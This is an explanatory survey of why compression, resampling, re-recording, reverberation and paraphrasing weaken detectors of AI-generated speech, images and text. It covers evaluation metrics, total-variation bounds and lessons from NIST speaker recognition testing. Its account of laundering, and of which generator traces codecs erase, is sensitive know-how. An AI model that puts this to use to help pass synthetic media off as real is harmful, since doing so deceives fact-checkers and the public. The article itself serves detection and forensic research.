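# How compression, re-recording, paraphrasing and laundering affect detectors of AI-made content

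## What does a detector of AI-made content measure?

A detector of AI-made content is a program that reads a file (a recording, image, video or passage of text) and returns a score for how likely it is that a generative model produced it. Fact-checkers, journalists and fraud investigators use detectors to separate synthetic material from real material, which speech researchers call bona fide. A detector uses only the file itself. With watermarking, whoever runs the generator hides a signal in its output, and a checker later searches for that signal. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) compares the two approaches.

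A detector's score reflects artifacts, the measurable traces that a generator leaves in its output. Before a file is checked, it passes through a channel of microphones, phone lines, compression and platforms, each of which can alter those traces. Researchers have mostly trained and tested detectors on clean files. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) puts robustness to telephone bandwidth, echoing rooms and overlapping speech first among the properties developers still have to establish.

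Suppose someone clones a politician's voice and sends the clip through a chat app. A recipient plays it aloud for a journalist, who records it on a second phone and runs that recording through a detector. Sending, playing and re-recording the clip each change the sound.

1. Sending compresses it. A chat app uses a codec, a method of compressing and restoring sound, and Opus is a common choice. According to *High-Quality, Low-Delay Music Coding in the Opus Codec* (2016), Opus runs at anything from 6 to 510 kilobits per second and at sampling rates from 8 to 48 kHz. A recording holds no frequencies above half its sampling rate, so the lowest setting removes everything above 4 kHz.
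2. Saving may compress the clip again, and it often replaces the metadata that recorded when and with what software somebody made the file.
3. Playing it adds the loudspeaker's distortion and the reflections of the room.
4. Recording it adds background noise and the character of the second phone's microphone. The phone may also suppress noise and adjust the volume before it compresses the result once more.

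The journalist ends up with the same words in recognisably the same voice, but almost none of the waveform matches the original. Step 1 alone can be decisive. The 2025 survey reports that much of the usable evidence lies above 8 kHz, in traces left by the vocoder (the network that produces the final waveform), and that Opus discards this band. Opus does so only at its lower settings, so knowing that a recording was compressed with Opus isn't enough to tell how much evidence is left.

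Analysts sometimes have only a re-recording to work from. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025), by Wojciak and anlen of the human-rights organisation WITNESS, describes leaked audio of an alleged WhatsApp conversation of Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia. The analysts had only a recording of it playing on another device. A live call would have changed the sound in further ways. *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sender's software suppresses noise and cancels echo, the network loses packets, and the receiver's software adjusts the volume and may fill in missing frequencies.

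### Kinds of detector

Many detectors are classifiers trained directly on generator artifacts. Developers show a neural network many labelled real and synthetic files, and training adjusts the network until its scores separate the two. Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, built a detector of this type for images. It scores 800 randomly placed patches of 96 by 96 pixels, averages the 600 highest scores and labels the image synthetic if the average is above zero. Patches that small show little of the scene, which encourages the network to rely on fine texture. They also filtered out the visible content of many images and averaged the frequency spectra of what remained. Only the real photographs had no peaks. The peaks in images that had passed through the image generator Stable Diffusion come from resampling inside its autoencoder, the part that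 compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Speech detectors of this type take a spectrogram or the raw waveform as input. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression* (2026) uses a much simpler method, based on just four statistics of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. It presents them as evidence that an expert can explain in court and does not claim competitive accuracy.

Other detectors put a classifier on top of a large pretrained encoder, a network that has learned the general structure of speech or images from huge collections not labelled as real or fake. The encoder converts each short slice of the input into a list of numbers, and a much smaller classifier learns to turn those numbers into a score. For speech, Xue and colleagues use a common pairing, the multilingual encoder XLSR and the classifier AASIST. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) fine-tunes another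 encoder, WavLM, on four-second segments, with training objectives that pull the representations of real speech together and push those of synthetic speech away. Image detectors can use encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. A pretrained network does not guarantee accuracy. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) compared six open-source speech detectors on unprocessed files. The most accurate paired an encoder with AASIST, but the least accurate, which performed close to guessing, also used a pretrained network, the speech recogniser Whisper.

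One method of detecting AI-made text, which has no counterpart for sound or images, uses a language model's word probabilities. The model goes through the passage from left to right and assigns a probability *p* to each word, given the words before it. The surprise of a word is −log₂ *p*, and the detector averages this over the passage. If four successive words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their surprises are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 1.5. A writer who chooses less predictable words might produce 1/2, 1/64, 1/4 and 1/8, an average of 3. Generators mostly pick likely words, so a low average suggests a machine. But legal boilerplate and the prose of people who write in set phrases also have low averages, so refined versions compare the passage's surprise with the level expected for the model's own output in the same place. This evidence survives copying and pasting but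 not changes to the words. Many other text detectors are ordinary classifiers trained on labelled human and machine prose.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

All of these programs output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the cut-off that separates "synthetic" scores from the rest. Software from the voice-security company Pindrop scores every four seconds of speech. It reports synthetic speech for scores above 60, no synthetic speech for scores below 40, and neither result for scores in between. The table gives invented counts for a detector that scores clips from 0 to 100, tested on 100 real and 100 synthetic clips before and after processing.

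| Score | Real, clean | Synthetic, clean | Real, processed | Synthetic, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 50 | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| 20–40 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| 40–60 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 60–80 | 8 | 25 | 12 | 20 |
| 80–100 | 2 | 35 | 8 | 10 |

In the clean columns, a detector with a threshold of 60 flags 25 + 35 = 60 of the 100 synthetic clips, a true positive rate of 60%. It also flags 8 + 2 = 10 of the 100 real clips, a false positive rate of 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of synthetic clips flagged and the share of real clips not flagged, which here is (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%. Guessing would give 50%. With the threshold at 40, the detector misses 20% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 20% of the real ones. Because these two error rates are the same, 20% is the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better, and guessing would give 50%.

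The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. Every synthetic clip is paired with every real one, and each pair earns one point if the synthetic clip scores higher, or half a point if both clips are in the same band. The AUROC is the total points divided by the number of pairs. The clean columns give 8,615 points from 10,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

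EER and AUROC measure how well a detector's scores separate the two classes. The other measures describe its decisions at one particular threshold, and a detector can separate the classes well but still make many errors at that threshold. In the comparison by Müller and colleagues, a detector named TCM-ADD had an EER of 13.3% on unprocessed files, so some threshold would have given it about 87% accuracy. At the threshold its developers had published, its accuracy was 73.5%. The gap comes from poor calibration, meaning that a threshold set on one kind of data does not work as well on another.

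A high true positive rate means little without the true negative rate, the share of real content that a detector correctly labels as real. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, ran a blind contest in which each team chose its own threshold. One team caught 86% of unprocessed synthetic speech but correctly labelled only 49% of real recordings. The winner caught 79% of the synthetic speech and correctly labelled 95% of the real recordings. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 0.67 for the first team and 0.87 for the winner.

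### Benign transformation and laundering

Most processing is innocent. A podcaster makes an MP3 to save space. In *TRIED*, their proposal for judging detection tools by practical use, anlen and Wojciak note that platforms re-encode what people post, often at lower quality and with the platform's own data added. Such processing is a benign transformation. Laundering is processing meant to disguise where a file came from, most often so that synthetic content passes as real. A forger who exports a cloned voice to MP3 in the hope of blurring the vocoder's traces has laundered it, even though the podcaster performs the same operation.

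Test designers draw the line between ordinary processing and laundering in different places, as one would expect if only intent separates the two. The SAFE contest put MP3, Opus and resampling in its ordinary-processing task, and car noise, added reverberation and re-recording through the air in its laundering task. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on ordinary media conditions, which include reverberation, background noise and the trimming of silence. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* counts trimming among the manipulations that people use to flip a detector's result.

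The same ambiguity arises in real investigations. Criterio.hn's *Hondurasgate* (2026) is a case report on three leaked recordings, allegedly of the former Honduran president Juan Orlando Hernández, that all have the thin sound of a telephone call. One forensic team, Deep Media, observed that forgers often add this sound to deepfakes to hide the manipulation. The other, Cauth AI, attributed it to the Opus format. This was too quick, since Opus can also carry full-bandwidth sound. Cauth AI also set aside its detectors' absolute scores because some of the models may never have been trained on similar audio. Both teams judged the first recording the least suspect and the other two possibly manipulated, but the audio did not establish whether the telephone sound was accidental or deliberate.

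In image forensics, "laundering" can also mean making a real photograph look synthetic. Mandelli and colleagues use the word for passing a real photograph through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which could let someone dismiss a genuine, incriminating picture as AI-made. Below, "laundering" on its own means hiding a synthetic origin.

### Distribution shift

A detector's score is reliable only for files that resemble the ones its developers trained it on. A difference between the files it is given and its training data is called a distribution shift, and it can occur without any tampering. In an example anlen and Wojciak give from the civil war in Sudan, detection models could not reach a conclusion about a suspected walkie-talkie recording because radio speech occupies a different frequency range from the speech in their training data.

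Xue and colleagues measured such a shift under controlled conditions by sending real and synthetic speech through seven communication platforms, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original recordings had an EER of 5.42% on clean test speech and 13.79% on average after transmission. Training the same model on transmitted speech instead lowered its EER on transmitted speech to 8.35% but raised it on clean speech to 9.57%, so clean audio can also be unfamiliar to a detector.

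The channel is only one source of shift. Models that Xue and colleagues trained on eight existing public datasets had EERs between 30% and 51% on the clean test files, before any platform had processed them. Those files came from other generators and speakers, and the models did worse on them than the home-trained detector did on transmitted files. In *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) gathered 254 hours of real and synthetic speech from four media platforms, and report that detectors with good results on public datasets do much worse across such changes of source. Their recordings are closer to what a fact-checker receives than laboratory recordings are, but a drop measured on them combines the effects of platform compression and unfamiliar generators. Only a comparison of the same files before and after processing can isolate the channel's effect.

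### Processing one class or both

A robustness test can process only the synthetic files (one-sided) or both the synthetic and the real files (two-sided). The invented table shows how much the results can differ. The one-sided test compares processed synthetic clips with clean real ones. At a threshold of 60, the detector catches 30% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60% and an AUROC of 0.71. The two-sided test compares the same synthetic clips with processed real ones. The false positive rate doubles to 20%, balanced accuracy drops to 55%, and AUROC drops to 0.59.

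The one-sided design fits a forger who degrades a fake while everyone else's recordings stay unchanged. SAFE used this design, and the winning team's balanced accuracy fell from 0.87 on raw synthetic speech to 0.80 after ordinary processing and 0.66 after laundering. Nearly all of the loss came from missed fakes. The team's true positive rate fell from 0.79 on raw speech to 0.39 after laundering, while the share of real recordings it correctly identified barely moved because those recordings were the same.

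The weakness of this design is that detectors can use the processing itself as a clue, because the organisers compressed only the fakes. Another SAFE team's detector caught 84% of synthetic speech when it was processed and 77% when it was not, and correctly identified 71% of real recordings both times. It probably scores compressed sound as synthetic, which would have helped it in this contest. The organisers limited this effect by including phone calls and digitised cassettes among the real recordings.

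Where a platform compresses everything that passes through it, the relevant test is two-sided, meaning that it processes both real and synthetic content. RADAR used this design, applying random chains of processing to both kinds of speech. Müller and colleagues also used it, playing real and synthetic speech over loudspeakers and re-recording both. Their best detector missed many re-recorded fakes but still labelled the real speech as real. Versions trained on certain older datasets labelled everything synthetic, apparently because they had learned to associate poor sound quality with fakery. A one-sided test, which re-records only the fakes, would have rated those versions as almost unaffected by re-recording.

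Two-sided tests also have limitations. RADAR ranks its entrants by EER, which uses the best threshold found after the scores are known. If processing raised every score by the same amount, the EER would not change, but a detector with a fixed threshold would begin to flag real speakers. Luong and colleagues also acknowledge that severe processing can give real speech some of the characteristics of synthetic speech, though they still labeled it real for simplicity.

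## Why does processing a file weaken the evidence?

Many of the traces that generators leave are in very high frequencies or faint, fine texture, where people do not notice them. Compression and transmission discard the same kind of detail to save space, so they remove evidence even when nobody intends it.

### Resampling and bandwidth

A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, because capturing a wave takes at least two measurements per cycle. A 16 kHz recording has 16,000 measurements per second, so it stops at 8 kHz. Converting a 48 kHz file to 16 kHz deletes everything from 8 to 24 kHz. Converting it back makes the file larger but does not restore those frequencies.

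Software that lowers a recording's sample rate has to filter out the high frequencies first, or they come back as false low ones. A 10 kHz tone measured 16,000 times a second gives the same numbers as a 6 kHz tone. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest in detecting synthetic and replayed speech. The organisers filtered 48 kHz re-recordings in this way and reduced them to 16 kHz. All the files the contest distributed were at 16 kHz, so a detector trained on them has learned nothing about sound above 8 kHz.

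A file's sampling rate sets only an upper limit on the frequencies it can contain. *HiFiTTS-2* (2025) estimated the true bandwidth of each recording in its speech dataset by counting frequencies within 50 decibels of the loudest one. Recordings at 24 kHz or below mostly filled the available range, but those at 48 kHz often had little in the highest bands. A file labelled 48 kHz may therefore have passed through an earlier step with a narrower bandwidth.

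Telephones carry an even narrower band. Wireless telephone speech usually occupies only 300 to 3400 Hz, according to *Bandwidth Extension of Narrowband Speech for Low Bit-Rate Wideband Coding* (2016), so artifacts at 100 Hz or 5 kHz do not reach the other end of such a line.

Processing a file can remove evidence that it was generated. The speech generator described in *On-device neural speech synthesis* (2021) computes speech at 24 kHz and then doubles the sample rate by interpolation, which mirrors the 0–12 kHz band into 12–24 kHz. The result has unnaturally high energy between 20 and 24 kHz, which people cannot hear. That excess would be strong evidence in the original 48 kHz file, but saving the file at 44.1 kHz removes the part above 22.05 kHz, and saving it at 16 kHz removes the whole mirrored band.

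Shrinking a picture deletes its finest detail and changes the spacing of any patterns that survive. At half size, a texture that repeated every eight pixels repeats every four, and a detector that learned the eight-pixel version may miss it.

### Rounding in JPEG

Lossy compression removes detail by rounding. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine, with a coefficient for the amount of each pattern. The encoder divides every coefficient by a step size and stores the result rounded to a whole number. The decoder multiplies the stored number by the same step. Finer patterns mostly get larger steps, because people notice errors in them less, and a lower quality setting enlarges all the steps.

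The steps below come from JPEG's standard table for brightness, as common software scales it.

| Pattern and quality | Coefficient | Step | Divided | Stored | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, quality 90 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Fine, quality 50 | 20 | 51 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine, quality 50 | 30 | 51 | 0.59 | 1 | 51 |
| Coarse, quality 50 | 20 | 12 | 1.67 | 2 | 24 |

A coefficient of 20 for the fine pattern produces a ripple of about three levels on a 256-level brightness scale, which is hard to see and a plausible size for a generator's artifact. At quality 90 the ripple survives intact. At quality 50 it vanishes, and no later processing can recover it, because any coefficient from −25 to 25 would also have been rounded to zero. A slightly stronger ripple, with a coefficient of 30, is decoded as much too strong. A coarse pattern of the same strength survives with a small error.

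*FAIR* (Haque, Murshed and colleagues, 2026) describes JPEG as a low-pass filter that destroys the fine textures many image detectors depend on. The comparison is approximate, because a low-pass filter removes all fine detail, whereas JPEG's rounding removes weak detail and leaves strong detail, such as the edge of a printed letter. Generator artifacts are usually weak, so rounding tends to remove them. Video codecs round in a similar way after predicting each frame from its neighbours.

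### Rounding in audio codecs

MP3 and AAC also convert short slices of a signal into frequency components and round their values. The encoder chooses the rounding steps for each slice using a model of human hearing. A loud sound masks quieter sounds close to it in frequency and time, so the encoder estimates how much error listeners won't hear in each band and makes the steps as large as that allows. At low bitrates, it usually discards the highest frequencies.

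Inaudible artifacts are among the first things an audio encoder discards. In the same recording, the encoder may erase a trace beneath a loud vowel but preserve it in a quieter passage, where there is less sound to mask the compression error.

Phone codecs use far fewer bits. The ASVspoof contest sent speech through two of them that sample at 8 kHz, A-law at 64 kilobits per second and GSM at 13. Both remove everything above 4 kHz, but GSM has a fifth as many bits for the rest. It describes speech as pulses passing through a filter that imitates the vocal tract, and the receiver rebuilds the waveform from that description. Two recordings with the same bandwidth can therefore hold very different amounts of evidence.

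### Traces that codecs add

Codecs leave their own traces, and some resemble a generator's. Heavy JPEG compression produces visible edges between blocks, which Haque and colleagues found may mislead a detector. Their training method steers image detectors away from fine texture and towards the layout of a scene. It helped at light compression, but at quality 50 one of their two detectors did worse than without it. They suggest this happened because the false edges looked like structure. The accuracy curves are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out others.

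JPEG's block edges could also confuse a detector that relies on repeating patterns. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion enlarges a small internal grid eightfold in each direction, which can leave a pattern that repeats every eight pixels. JPEG's block edges also repeat every eight pixels, so a heavily compressed photograph can have spectral peaks in the same places as a generated image.

In speech, the resemblance is often in the high frequencies. *SONAR* (2025) bases its detector on the observation that generators leave a "hole" there. Phone lines also leave a hole there, in both real and synthetic speech, and some systems then fill it. The 2016 telephone paper presents an algorithm that computes the 3.4–8 kHz band of a call from the narrow band that arrived, with as little as 500 bits per second of extra information. The upper half of the frequency range is then computed rather than recorded,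 even though the speaker is real. Neural codecs go further and rebuild the entire signal.

### Noise and reverberation

Background noise adds to a signal, whereas reverberation mixes the signal with delayed copies of itself. If a sound has the values 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, noise adds an unrelated number to each and might give 4.3, −0.2, 2.1, −0.3, 0.2. If a room instead returns half of each value one moment later and a quarter of it two moments later, the result is 4, 2, 3, 1, 0.5. The third value is the original 2 plus an echo of 1 from the first value, and the silent moments now contain echoes. This operation is convolution, and the list 1, 0.5, 0.25 is the room's impulse response. For an original sound *x*, noise *n* gives *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *n*(*t*), and a room with impulse response *h* gives *y*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*k*) *x*(*t* − *k*).

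Noise and reverberation need different remedies. Speaking louder or moving the microphone closer makes noise weaker relative to the voice. Speaking louder doesn't help with reverberation, because doubling the volume of the voice also doubles every echo. Software can estimate steady noise from the pauses between words, but an echo is made of the speech itself and changes with every syllable. Removing it requires the impulse response, which depends on the room and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and an analyst rarely knows any of these.

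Noise and reverberation damage evidence differently. Noise covers artifacts that are weaker than the noise in the same frequency band, and it often covers the top of the spectrum first because speech has little energy there. Reverberation strengthens some frequencies, weakens others and blurs timing. Detectors commonly analyse slices of about 25 milliseconds, but a room can ring for several hundred, so each slice contains echoes from many earlier ones. Artifacts in the sharp onset of a consonant are damaged most.

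### The limit on any detector

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources are. A real source produces each possible file with some probability, and so does a generator. TV is half the sum, over all possible files, of the absolute differences between the two probabilities. It is 0 if both sources produce every file equally often, and 1 if no file could come from both.

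The invented score table in the previous section gives a small example, with five score bands in place of all possible files. On clean clips, the shares of real and synthetic clips in each band differ by 45, 15, 10, 17 and 33 percentage points. Half the total is 60 points, so TV is 0.6. After processing, the differences are 10, 5, 5, 8 and 2 points, so TV falls to 0.15.

The ideal detector attributes each file to the source more likely to have produced it. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) both show that when real and synthetic files are equally common, its error rate is (1 − TV)/2. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2, which is 80% for the clean clips (achieved with a threshold of 40) and 57.5% for the processed ones.

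Processing cannot increase the total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic files if both go through the same processing. This is the data-processing inequality. Suppose a detector did better on compressed files than any detector could do on the originals. Compressing an original and then running that detector on the result would itself be a detector for originals, with the same higher accuracy, which contradicts the assumption. Gao and colleagues prove the inequality for TV, and *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) states it for a family of distances that includes TV.

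In a toy example from Gao and colleagues, human-written programs draw an all-black clip three times in four and an all-white clip otherwise, while programs written by a language model do the reverse. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of clips is 0.5, and the best detector is right 75% of the time. If the renderer instead produced the same clip from every program, TV would fall to 0 and no detector could do better than chance.

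The data processing inequality applies only when real and fake files go through the same processing. If a forger compresses only the fakes, the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake files may fall because the artifacts are gone, or rise because compression now marks the fakes. Paraphrasing only the machine-written text breaks the same condition, so the inequality does not determine whether it helps or hurts a detector.

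Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned TV into a limit on AUROC. At any threshold, a detector's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The best conceivable curve of true against false positives therefore starts at height TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. It leaves a triangle above it whose two equal sides have length 1 − TV. The area under the curve is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which gives:

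AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Best balanced accuracy | AUROC at most | Fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 | 21% |

The last column shows why a detector with a good AUROC can still be useless for accusing anyone. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of machine text at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89. Their theorem holds for any two sources, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the bound to generated images.

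Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that detection will get harder as language models improve. This argument also assumes that better models reduce the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. To test this, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups in web text with those in the output of four sizes of the language model GPT-2. The larger models' output was closer to the web text. But sorting words into groups is itself a form of processing that can hide differences, so these estimates are at best lower limits on the true distance. A falling lower limit suggests that the true distance is falling but does not prove it.

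### Longer and repeated samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one sample. Suppose a turn of phrase occurs in 60% of a generator's sentences and 40% of human ones, and nothing else separates them. TV for a single sentence is then 0.2, and the best detector is right 60% of the time. Small differences add up over many sentences, so a detector that checks whether the phrase occurs in most of them is right about 85% of the time with 25 independent sentences and about 98% with 101.

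Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the total variation distance (TV) between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, so long as the sources differ at all. The number of samples in their bound grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the number of samples needed. In one experiment, they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Longer passages also helped after paraphrasing, although paraphrasing lowered the results overall.

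Sadasivan and colleagues consider one passage at a time and expect the distance to shrink, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues assume a distance above zero, several samples known to come from the same source, and an ideal detector that knows both probability distributions. Their proof also covers samples that depend on one another, but a detector then needs more of them. These assumptions are reasonable for their example, a social media account with many posts, but a teacher with one essay has no second sample. Schnell sees no contradiction between the results and adds that extra text never makes the ideal detector worse but may not make it better.

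A longer recording helps a detector only if processing has left some difference between real and generated speech. If a generator's only artifact lay above 4 kHz and the speech came through a phone line, even an hour of the call contains no trace of it. If a weak artifact survived, a longer recording helps, but less than the sentence example suggests, because successive seconds of one call share a speaker, a generator, a room and a phone, and so are far from independent.

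### Surviving evidence that a detector does not use

TV limits how accurate the ideal detector can be. An actual detector uses only part of what a file contains, so its accuracy can fall sharply while much of the evidence remains. Scoring a file is itself a form of processing, so TV between the scores is never larger than TV between the files. The drop from 0.6 to 0.15 in the invented table measures what that detector lost, and the processed clips may still differ by much more.

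Some detectors discard evidence before they analyze a file. *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* (2026), a paper on fake singing, notes that existing systems typically work at a 16 kHz sampling rate. Such a system removes everything above 8 kHz, even from a pristine 44.1 kHz song. It would also remove the mirrored band of the 2021 speech generator.

Detectors with different encoders also depend on different parts of the same sound. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2026) tested four detectors on 16 kHz mixtures of speech and background sound, muting one frequency band at a time. Where only the speech was fake, muting everything below 0.8 kHz raised the equal error rate (EER) of a detector built on the XLSR encoder from 21.2% to 32.5%, while muting 7.2–8 kHz raised it only to 22.4%. For a detector built on Whisper, muting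 the lowest band raised the EER from 23.2% to 26.7%, and muting the top band raised it to 28.4%. The same filter can therefore harm one detector much more than another. When the background sound was the fake part, the top band mattered most for all four detectors.

These figures reflect more than lost evidence, because Ge and colleagues muted the bands only during testing, so the detectors also met a kind of sound they had never trained on. Muting the top band even helped a detector built on the audio language model Qwen2-Audio, whose error rate on fake speech fell from 23.7% to 21.4%. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because, as Gao and colleagues note, a practical classifier can benefit from preprocessing that adds no information. Here, muting apparently removed something misleading.

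*SONAR* offers more direct evidence of unused information. Its developers fed only the sound above 4 kHz to speech encoders and trained a simple classifier on the output. The equal error rate (EER) was 32.5% with a standard detector's encoder and 26.6% with the same architecture after their own training, which processes low and high frequencies separately. The files therefore contained high-frequency artifacts that the standard encoder did not fully use. The paper describes standard detectors as ignoring these artifacts, which is too strong, since 32.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

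Evidence in the middle of the speech band is more likely to survive a phone line. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression* expresses the damage from a codec as a share of the original gap between real and synthetic speech. The first formant averaged 666 Hz in real speech and 553 Hz in synthetic speech, so a codec that shifted the measurement by 11 Hz would do damage equal to about a tenth of the 113 Hz gap. Features that summarise fine spectral detail start with smaller gaps, and codecs alter that detail. According to the paper, its stable results describe the formant-measuring software on degraded audio and may not mean that the resonance itself survived. One of the six generators in the training data averaged about 660 Hz, so its speech showed almost no gap even before compression.

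Retraining a detector on processed files is a practical way to find out whether evidence survived. When Xue and colleagues trained their model on transmitted speech instead of originals, it made fewer errors on transmitted speech, and that improvement must come from information that was still in the files. The retrained model still did worse on transmitted speech than the original model had done on clean speech. That gap could reflect destroyed evidence or imperfect training, so a retrained detector's failure does not prove that nothing is left. We can be certain a trace is gone only if we know what the channel did to the file, for instance that it cut off every frequency at which the trace could have appeared.

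## What did speaker recognition testing learn about changing phones and microphones?

Speaker recognition software decides whether two recordings contain the same person's voice. A bank might store a customer's voice from one phone call and compare it with the caller's voice on the next. The two calls often come through different phones, so the software has to distinguish a change of speaker from a change of equipment. Engineers have worked on this since the 1990s, largely through shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Detectors of synthetic speech now have to handle the same changes in equipment, and they use many of the tools developed for speaker recognition.

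### The NIST evaluations

Before 1996, research groups tested their systems on private recordings with their own measures, which made reliable comparison difficult, according to the editorial *Two decades into Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2020). In 1996, NIST began sending every participant the same recordings and withholding the answers. In *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*, Przybocki, Martin and Le explain that each trial pairs a known speaker with a test recording. The recording contains the known speaker's voice in a target trial and someone else's in an impostor trial. The system must return a yes-or-no decision and a confidence score. Participants could publish their own results but not direct comparisons with other groups' results, so a group could try a risky technique without public embarrassment.

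NIST made its speaker recognition tests harder over time. Early rounds used English telephone conversations, and later ones added mobile calls, bilingual speakers, room microphones, interviews and background noise, according to *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems*, Gonzalez-Rodriguez's history of the tests up to 2014. Each change exposed a weakness. Cutting the test recording from 30 seconds to 3 raised the equal error rate (EER) from 6% to 15%. When speakers used one language in the first recording and another in the second, the EER rose from 3% to 8%.

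Because the tests kept changing, a lower error rate could mean a better system or easier recordings. The best 2005 system had about half the equal error rate of the best 2004 system. To find out why, a couple of groups ran their stored 2004 systems on the 2005 recordings. The new recordings were slightly easier, but that explained only a small part of the gain. The same check would be useful for detectors of synthetic speech, whose test sets also change from year to year.

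### Carbon and electret handsets

Most telephones in the 1990s had either a carbon-button microphone, which distorts loud speech, or an electret microphone, which is more faithful. In *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition*, Heck and Weintraub measured how much this difference affected speaker recognition on the 1996 NIST recordings. They used the hardest part of the data, in which the system was given two minutes of a man's speech from one phone call and had to recognise him from 30 seconds of another.

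| Phone used in the second call | EER | Impostors accepted when 10% of true speakers are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Different number, same type of handset | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Different number, different type of handset | 25.9% | 47.0% |

Changing the phone line made little difference to the equal error rate (EER), but changing the type of microphone more than quadrupled it. In *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues (2000) also list handset type among the factors that affected results in the 1998 evaluation.

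In Heck and Weintraub's tests, switching to a different type of handset lowered the average scores of both true speakers and impostors, and narrowed the gap between them. True speakers averaged 1.40 and impostors −0.29 on the same type of handset, compared with 0.20 and −0.69 on different types. If the scores followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a threshold that wrongly rejected about 7% of true speakers and accepted about 7% of impostors on matching handsets would reject roughly 82% of true speakers on mismatched ones. Resetting the threshold would correct much of this, but even the best threshold would leave an equal error rate (EER) of 25.9%.

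Microphones later made the problem harder. NIST's data collectors recorded some phone conversations through eight other microphones at the same time, including an ear-bud, a distant microphone and a micro-cassette recorder. Systems trained only on telephone speech had an EER of about 2% on telephone test speech and between 4% and 8% on the other microphones, according to Gonzalez-Rodriguez. The speakers and conversations were the same, so the equipment and its position in the room probably account for most of the increase. Engineers had earlier dealt with two handset types, but now they had to handle a continuous range of combinations of microphones, rooms and phone networks.

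### Cepstral mean subtraction

The oldest standard remedy cleans up the sound before any comparison. Speech software commonly describes each short slice of sound by its cepstrum, a short list of numbers computed from the logarithm of the spectrum. If a phone strengthens or weakens each frequency by a fixed factor, the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition, so the phone adds the same constant to a given cepstral number in every slice.

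Cepstral mean subtraction removes that constant by subtracting the recording's average. Suppose one cepstral number takes the values 3, 5 and 4 in three successive slices. The average is 4, and subtraction leaves −1, 1 and 0. A phone that adds 2 to each value produces 5, 7 and 6. The average is now 6, and subtraction again leaves −1, 1 and 0. Subtraction also removes any constant feature of the speaker's voice.

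Cepstral mean subtraction works only if the channel acts as a fixed filter. A carbon microphone distorts loud sounds more than quiet ones, so no single constant describes its effect. Channels can also change during a call. Heck and Weintraub used cepstral mean subtraction in all their experiments and still got the 25.9% EER. Engineers later added feature warping, which adjusts the distribution of each cepstral number over a three-second sliding window.

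### Score normalisation

Other remedies correct the score instead of the audio. Almost anyone scores fairly high against some speakers' voice models, so one threshold cannot suit every speaker. To correct for this, Z-norm scores a set of impostor recordings against each speaker's model in advance. It then subtracts the mean of those scores from every later score against that model and divides the result by their standard deviation.

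Suppose impostors score an average of 1 against Anna's model and 0 against Ben's, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. A new recording that scores 1.5 against Anna's model gets a normalised score of (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, which is ordinary for an impostor. The same raw score against Ben's model becomes 3, which few impostors would reach.

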